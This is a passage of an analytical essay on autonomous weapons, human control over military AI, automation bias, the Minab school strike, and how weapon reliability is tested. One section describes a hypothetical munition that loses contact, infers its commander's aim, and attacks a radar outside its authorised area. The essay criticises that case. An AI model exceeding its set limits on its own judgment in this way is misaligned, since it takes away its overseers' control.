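The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted what it would do. The commanding officer ordered its use, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) defines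 it as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

A common reply is that somebody always decided to deploy the weapon. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of human decisions, and with it a chain of responsibility, leads to every deployment. Sometimes this does identify a culpable person, since an officer who sends an untested munition into a town is reckless. But a chain of decisions does not show that anyone in it is culpable. In the case of the families on the tractors, the engineers, the manufacturer and the staff may all have done their work properly. A soldier who saw the families and fired anyway could stand trial, but perhaps nobody can when the munition attacks them.

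Supporters of autonomous weapons can point out that ordinary weapons leave the same gap. If a shell with a faulty fuse lands on a house despite everyone's care, nobody is guilty either, though the state may owe compensation. Few people conclude from this that artillery is unethical. The comparison works for malfunctions, but the munition on the farmland was working properly when it selected a target, and a person who made the same selection would have had to justify it.

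Governments could also close the gap by declaring the commander responsible for whatever the weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that this would be unfair to commanders who lack the necessary knowledge, and hard to enforce, because criminal courts usually require knowledge or intent. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon. Few generals could assess all of it unaided, since it includes the weapon's accuracy compared with weapons that people operate, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could deactivate it immediately, how well its software resists tampering, and how well its operators are trained.

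Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, draws the opposite conclusion. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told the experts that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This argument is persuasive for weapons that nobody understands, but it does not establish that a person must approve each strike. Responsibility requires someone who understood the weapon, could have limited it and knew they would answer for it, and a careful commander can meet all three conditions before launch.

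### The argument from dignity

The argument from dignity is that whoever takes a life should be able to recognise the victim as a person and decide not to kill, but a machine can only match sensor data to a target profile. Like the ICRC's moral objection to machines that target people, this argument does not depend on how many mistakes the machines make. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told governments in 2013 that human rights require people to "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported.

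Article 36 also argued that complying with a legal rule has moral value only for those who could choose not to, and that nobody proposes to build weapons that are free to commit war crimes. If machines took over weighing civilian lives against military advantage, it argued, the law would no longer rest on individuals' moral decisions, even if the machines' results were correct.

Critics reply that soldiers have never given their victims this kind of attention. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away does not consider each person in it, and a landmine kills without anyone considering the victim. The person reviewing the recommendation tool's output has a few seconds for each building and gives the people inside very little recognition.

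Defenders of the argument can accept the point about the reviewer, since they want better human decisions, not just nominal ones. They can also answer that existing indignities are no reason to add another, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. But these replies will not persuade people who care most about the civilians a more accurate machine could save. The argument is also narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. It gives no reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and only a weak one to object to a torpedo that hunts unmanned submarines. It most naturally supports a rule against machines that select people as targets, like the one the ICRC proposes.

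Many members of the public seem to share the intuition. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, the United States and Germany, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that use, but this view had little connection with attitudes to military AI as a whole. The best predictor of general support was a belief that AI is beneficial. The survey suggests that people distinguish between a machine that advises and one that kills, though it does not show that the intuition is right.

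### Control or command?

Many soldiers find the debate oddly focused on the operator. The person who fires usually did not decide the attack's purpose, its limits or what risks were acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad storming a building and ask whether meaningful control lies with the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the local commander who authorises the raid, or each soldier who has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. All of them make significant decisions, so a rule that covered only the soldiers would leave out most of the human control.

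Hepworth and colleagues build on this by proposing to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them choose the method. A machine would receive the commander's intent in a form it can process, then act on its own initiative within that intent. They argue that direct control suits war badly because a whole unit, not just one operator, must be accountable for the use of force, because an enemy will jam the link between operator and machine, and because waiting for a person sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy worth having.

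They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this but is out of radio contact, so it takes the detour because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour when the message gets through.

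This is sensible for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. A munition ordered to destroy radars inside a rectangle might find one just outside it, lose its link, infer that the commander's main aim was to destroy radars, and attack. Operating limits exist to prevent such attacks. A human subordinate may sometimes be right to exceed orders, but understands the reasons behind the limit and can face a court martial for misjudging them. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that intent and initiative apply only in some contexts.

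Their target is also narrower than it appears, because they define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require such oversight. A commander who understands a weapon, sets its limits and answers for its use would already satisfy the tracing condition.

An older version of the term avoids the difficulty. According to Hepworth and colleagues, S. Kate Devitt introduced "meaningful human command" in 2023 and modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients state what doctors may do if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would likewise specify in advance which well-bounded actions a weapon may take in various situations. In the changed story, the munition would hold fire unless the commander had authorised attacks outside the rectangle. This version is more convincing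 because it moves control to the commander without letting the machine decide when the commander's limits matter.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments' most explicit promises of human authority concern nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement.

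The three Western governments' 2022 commitment covers more than the final decision. Suppose software warns of a missile attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president gives the order, a human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi wanted. But if nobody could check the warning, people had no control over an action critical to informing that decision, which would break the 2022 commitment. Like the reviewer with the list of buildings, the president would make the final decision without knowing enough to make it well.

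These promises about nuclear weapons are easier to make than a promise about weapons in general, because very few people can order a nuclear strike, their governments have always wanted tight control over such strikes, and a mistake could kill millions. No comparable agreement covers conventional strikes, and commanders may order hundreds of those in a day.

Both statements are political commitments, with no inspections or penalties, and Russia has joined neither. Biden left office two months after the meeting in Lima, and the affirmation does not legally bind later presidents. The United States had also included the three governments' sentence in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other states endorsed that November. American law provides somewhat firmer support, because in the defence authorisation act for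 2025 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That principle covers the step between the president's order and the launch, but does not address how much AI may shape the advice the president acts on.

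## Does a person with the final say actually decide?

Armed forces often respond to the demand for human control by having a person approve each strike. This protects civilians only if that person would refuse a bad recommendation, and a signature does not show whether anyone checked the evidence.

Automation bias, or over-trust, is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under-trust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject the output even when it is more reliable than the reviewer's own judgement. It gets less attention but can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,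 rejected that output.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

The largest experiment on over-trust in a military task dates from 2022. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. The experiment ran as follows:

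1. Participants practised on five pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some distinguishing features partly or wholly hidden.
3. After most answers, a "team member" gave advice. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.
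4. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the description of the adviser revealed nothing about its real accuracy.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers in 18 per cent of rounds, while people who had identified none did so in over 25 per cent.

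Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so the people who deferred most did not necessarily defer too much. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helped people defer at the right moments. Among those who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

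### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. To measure over-trust, they used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice themselves.

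The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets, or about one in twelve, and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but this made little difference to the public.

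Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they had got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the public. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI tools. Statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned.

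The study's result on under-trust is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that under-trust is far more common than over-trust and that training does little to reduce it. But they count advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. Their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the estimated number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser (2,360 × 0.5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The "rejections" therefore seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues note that the measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

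### What changes in a targeting cell

A targeting cell differs from these surveys in ways that probably increase over-trust. Survey participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while a reviewer of targets usually sees the software's recommendation first. Participants also judged only ten pictures, so fatigue had little effect. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an army would keep using.

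This last difference matters because people check a machine less when it is usually right. A 2016 review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes 10,000 strike recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. That leaves 400 bad strikes. An improved version makes only 200 wrong recommendations, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 20 per cent of them, leaving 160 bad strikes. The improved version is clearly preferable, but reviewers now stop 40 bad strikes instead of 600, so a safety case that still counted on them to catch most errors would be wrong.

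Under-trust often starts with a visible failure. Research cited by Horowitz and Kahn found that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. The same reviewer might therefore approve hundreds of recommendations with little thought, see one go badly wrong, and then start rejecting good ones.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Harder rounds made participants about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after an AI's advice, but these rounds had both less time and better-hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Stress can also make people less likely to follow a machine, as it did aboard the Vincennes. The best-known result on workload is from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator missed many failures of an automated monitoring system when they also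 had to steer and manage fuel, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task.

Language models add another difficulty, because they can write a fluent explanation for any recommendation. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants judged answers to quiz questions, and an intelligence officer might be more sceptical. But an officer who reads a well-written summary of forty reports, without time to open any of them, is in a similar position.

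### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy Hornet, killing three airmen in total. Nobody disputes that the Patriot's automation contributed. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in its tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones, as well as an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

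The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary explains how the first shootdown happened. The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria for one. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its own equipment had failed. The crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

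The crew had the final say in the ordinary sense that they could have held fire. But they did not have in front of them the information that contradicted the machine, and waiting seemed likely to get them killed. Calling their decision simply a lapse of individual judgement would be misleading. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

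### Targeting systems in Gaza

Israel's army has used systems known as the Gospel and Lavender during its war in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues describe them as tools that recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. How much people checked the results is in dispute.

The main allegation comes from an April 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the investigation, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and contributing nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man.

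The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence human commanders had chosen to accept.

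Even if that explanation is true, the reviewers may still have been acting as a rubber stamp. If commanders decide that a certain score is good enough, an officer who sees a name above that score has little left to decide and may well take 20 seconds. In that case, the important human decision was the choice of threshold. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would largely settle the dispute, but the army has not published any.

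### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. It also reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that both militaries were using Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped staff process large amounts of data quickly, and said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

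The software lets far fewer people do this work. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a team of twenty in one US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller team also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a target is a school.

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In March two US officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. That finding contradicted President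 Trump, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian station KEYT. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way, and it had published nothing by early December. The account below therefore relies mostly on unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

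The school stood on land that was once part of the military compound. Satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

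People had at least one more chance to catch the error. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old records needed checking again. Commanders set these aside to move quickly, three people told CNN (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated the records on mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached many fixed sites. Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

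| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | A preliminary US finding, according to officials; the Pentagon has published no final report |
| The targeting database was out of date | Reported by officials in several accounts; satellite images confirm that the site had changed |
| Commanders set aside alerts about old records | Alleged by unnamed sources; US officials neither confirmed nor denied it |
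| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Alleged by unnamed officials; its maker, Palantir, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school by itself | No public evidence; the Pentagon says that its AI does not select targets autonomously |

The original error was in a record that people had failed to update, and a paper filing system could have passed it on just as easily. If AI contributed, it did so less directly. Maven may have let planners assemble a target list faster than anyone could check it, and some staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning from it to mean that the intelligence was sound. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. That may be contractually correct, but it means users were relying on a check that nobody had promised them.

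If both news organisations' sources are right, some staff wrongly trusted Maven to warn them, while their commanders disregarded alerts that another system did give. In that case, automation bias alone does not explain the strike. Commanders in a hurry might have ignored the same alerts even without any AI, and nobody outside the inquiry can yet say how much difference Maven made.

The legal criticism does not depend on whether a person actually made the decision. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike on the town of Lamerd.

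The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Straight Arrow News reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials believe the dismantled programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. These officials may have an interest in defending their own work, but the programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, which is the kind of check the school needed. Service members now use Maven and another AI tool for some of these assessments, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

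### The doctrine of April 2026

A few weeks after the strike, the US military approved but did not publish the revised targeting doctrine, which foresees AI initiating actions while a human monitors. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates actions. It also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

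These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and do not authorise any particular system. Elsewhere the document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. It also keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year review, and it is unclear whether they reflect anything learned in Iran.

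Changing a person's role from initiating strikes to monitoring them reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If an operator who must initiate each strike is distracted for a minute, the target survives for another minute. If the AI initiates strikes and the operator only monitors, a strike during that minute goes ahead. Psychologists call the operator's mistake in the second case an error of omission, a failure to act because no alarm sounded. The West Point study could not measure such errors because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. We can therefore infer little from its fairly encouraging results about how officers would perform as monitors.

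Supporters of monitoring have a reasonable case in air defence. A monitor who understands the system and stops it once a year may exercise more judgement than a reviewer who approves everything. Their case is weaker when the target is a building that has been on a target list for ten years.

When asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. An official told NOTUS that the department maintains this in Directive 3000.09, but the directive contains no such rule. The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

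People approved the strike on the school, so having a human involved cannot be enough. The Pentagon's assurance doesn't specify which decisions are critical, how long the person has to make each one, or what information they can see. Holding the operator responsible is sound in principle, but it is unfair to an operator whose superiors have already told them to disregard the alerts.

### Making approval count

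Independent evidence has the most support among the proposed remedies for nominal approval. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

The evidence has to be independent of the recommendation. A reviewer of the Minab target who opened Maven, the target folder and the strike list might have found the same label in all three, copied from one old entry. A recent satellite image would have shown the fence and the playground. The simplest rule would require the reviewer to look at such an image and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the software's answer. Participants in both aircraft experiments worked in this order, and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya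 and Gajos supports it. People in that experiment relied less on wrong AI advice about meals when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They disliked the designs that worked best, so military staff would probably not choose those designs if given the choice.

Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The changes include new open sources of data on where civilians are, dozens of adjustments to Maven, and AI checks of how buildings are used. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that some officials and experts privately think a repeat is still quite likely. An automated comparison with public maps could well have caught the Minab error. But if staff already assumed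 that Maven would warn them of such errors, they may rely on it even more now that it is supposed to, and the next mistake could be one it does not check for.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, because software can keep the approval button inactive until the time has passed. The evidence that it helps is mostly indirect. Buçinca and colleagues tested waiting as one of their designs, but a reviewer can look at a wrong label for five minutes instead of 20 seconds and still miss the error. The rule makes sense only if reviewers have something to check in that time, and it can't apply to air defence.

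The nearest evidence on whether recording a reason helps is a study of accountability that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students at a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to justify a decision may work in a similar way, but the study did not test written reasons for strikes. How the reason is recorded would matter, because people would soon choose "target verified" out of habit if it were the first option in a drop-down menu. A stronger version would tie the requirement to alerts, so that when a record is out of date, the system could block approval until a named officer either updates it or writes down why the strike can't wait. Commanders in a hurry could still override the alert, but investigators would know who had done so and why.

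Research on workload supports capping the number of cases per reviewer, although no experiment shows what the cap should be. A cap is also not enough on its own. The Israeli officer described making dozens of approvals a day at 20 seconds each. At that rate, 60 approvals would take only about 20 minutes, so volume alone does not explain the haste.

The usual objection to all of these rules is that war moves too fast, but there is probably enough time to review the targets of planned strikes. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 333 hours, or 42 people working one eight-hour shift each. Adding a second, independent reviewer for every target would have raised that to 84 people, a small fraction of the 2,000 staff in the 2003 cell. The planners also knew about fixed sites like the one in Minab long before the war began. Collecting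 fresh images and finding qualified reviewers would take more effort, but an army that can assemble 1,000 targets for one day can also assign someone to look at each of them.

Commanders could also measure whether their reviewers are deciding anything. In exercises, they could mix known errors into the recommendations, such as a clinic still labelled as a military site, and count how many the reviewers reject. They would also need to count the valid targets rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If a team approves nearly all the planted errors, its review of real strikes gives civilians very little protection.

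## How reliable must a system be, and how can that be shown?

Planted errors show what share of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. The number they miss also depends on how often the software is wrong. An autonomous weapon may have no reviewer after launch. Developers often describe reliability with a single percentage, but "99 per cent reliable" could mean that a weapon launches properly 99 times in 100, that it finds 99 per cent of targets, or that it hits the wrong thing once in 100 attacks.

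### What a reliability claim has to state

A testable reliability claim includes a failure rate, the task, the operating conditions and a confidence level. For a radar-hunting munition, the claim might be "The munition attacks something other than the two listed radar models in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements over open farmland in summer daylight (95 per cent confidence)."

Even a simple weapon's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, notes that a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if its owner knows how to keep the sand out. The article concludes that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task and a particular user. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source will predictably hit a civilian transmitter if someone fires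 it in the wrong place, so testers have to count such strikes as failures even though the missile worked as designed.

A targeting system can mistakenly flag something that is not a valid target or miss something that is. Developers can usually make one error less common by changing the confidence score required to flag a target, but this makes the other more common, so any claim about the system's reliability should give both error rates.

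### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose testers want to show that a munition fails in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers choose n so that a munition with a failure rate of exactly p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

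(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so they need 299 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

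The 95 per cent figure means that a munition which fails once in 100 engagements would pass only about one such test in twenty. It is not the probability that a munition which has passed is good enough.

The test can also reject weapons that meet the requirement. A munition that fails once in 200 engagements, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Developers therefore have to build something much more reliable than required or pay for a longer test that tolerates some failures. They may also be tempted to repeat the test until the weapon passes. A munition that fails once in 100 engagements has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, so a pass is weak evidence of reliability unless the testers also disclose any failed tests.

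Live trials soon become unaffordable. If each trial cost $100,000, an invented figure, 299 trials would cost about $30 million and 2,995 about $300 million. Showing that a hazard is "improbable" under the Pentagon's hazard standard, meaning its probability is below one in a million, would take about three million trials, so such a claim has to rest mainly on analysis of the design.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not small for an army that uses a weapon often. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 engagements is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Over the 5,500 targets that the United States hit in the first twelve days of the Iran war, that rate would produce five or six failures on average, and the chance of none would be less than half a per cent.

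### Why half the alarms can be false

The share of flagged objects that are valid targets depends on how common targets are, as well as on the software. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are valid targets. Its classifier, the software that sorts vehicles into targets and non-targets, correctly flags 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles.

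| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 valid targets | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other vehicles | 99 | 9,801 |

Only 95 of the 194 flags (49 per cent) are right. If the classifier sends its flags to an analyst, about half of the analyst's cases are false alarms. If it controls a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, about half of the attacks are on the wrong vehicle. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, because the classifier identifies 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would also be 99 per cent accurate.

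Testers can easily miss this problem, since a convenient set of test pictures might contain equal numbers of targets and other vehicles. The same classifier would produce 4,750 true flags and 50 false ones, and 99 per cent of its flags would be right. The proportion of targets can also change during a battle. If the enemy withdraws overnight and leaves only ten targets among the 10,000 vehicles, about 9 per cent of the flags will be right, even with the same software.

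For 95 per cent of flags to be right in the original example, the classifier could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 other vehicles, or about 1 in 2,000. To demonstrate that, testers would have to run it on nearly 6,000 non-target vehicles without a single false flag.

### From the test range to the field

The formula requires independent trials, which are harder to obtain than 6,000 pictures. Suppose the testers photograph 20 lorries 300 times each. If the classifier recognises a lorry correctly in one picture, it will probably do so in the next, so the extra pictures add little information. If the correlation between results for the same lorry is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics, 6,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5), shows that the 6,000 pictures are equivalent to about 40 independent trials. Forty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7 per cent.

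Surroundings cause a similar problem. Suppose a munition completes 299 trials without a failure, but only 19 of them take place in blowing dust. Those 19 trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 14 per cent in dust. An army fighting in a desert would therefore know far less about the weapon's reliability than if all 299 trials had taken place in dust. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. Testers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of trials for each important condition, though nobody can list every condition in advance.

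Identical units can also fail together. *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI* (2026), an article reposted on a blog, reports that in May 2025 all 30 AI drone boats in a US Navy launch idled in the water after their systems rejected their inputs. Their maker, Anduril, dismissed this and other reported failures as "a small handful of alleged setbacks". Stopped boats are fairly harmless, but a targeting fault could also affect many units at once. If each of 20 munitions independently has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack, and several at once are very unlikely. If a shared flaw causes every failure, the chance of any wrong attack falls to 1 per cent, but then all 20 go wrong together. The average number of wrong attacks is 0.2 in both cases, so a commander cannot tell from the failure rate alone how many wrong attacks could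 happen at once. Because units can share a flaw, launching 30 boats at once in the same harbour is also closer to one trial of their software than to 30 separate trials.

Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Strictly, a new version is a new system, so its count of trials restarts at zero. In practice, testers can rerun automated checks, repeat every case that earlier versions got wrong, and save live trials for functions that have changed. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive takes roughly this approach, requiring tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and extra tests for each new operating state.

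### When the system is an AI agent

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools and sources, are even harder to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see what such testing can achieve. They conclude that testers may complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect an agent to behave the same way in the field.

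Errors accumulate over tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time completes all of them correctly only 82 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. They usually are not, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. An agent's behaviour may also change without a software update. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of shipping and passes it on to each new watch officer, mixing observations with its own earlier inferences. Its stored memory now affects what it does, but the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

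Sampling also becomes difficult. Testers normally group similar cases and try one from each group. In another scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and also moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might class both as "reassign a unit" and try only the harmless one.

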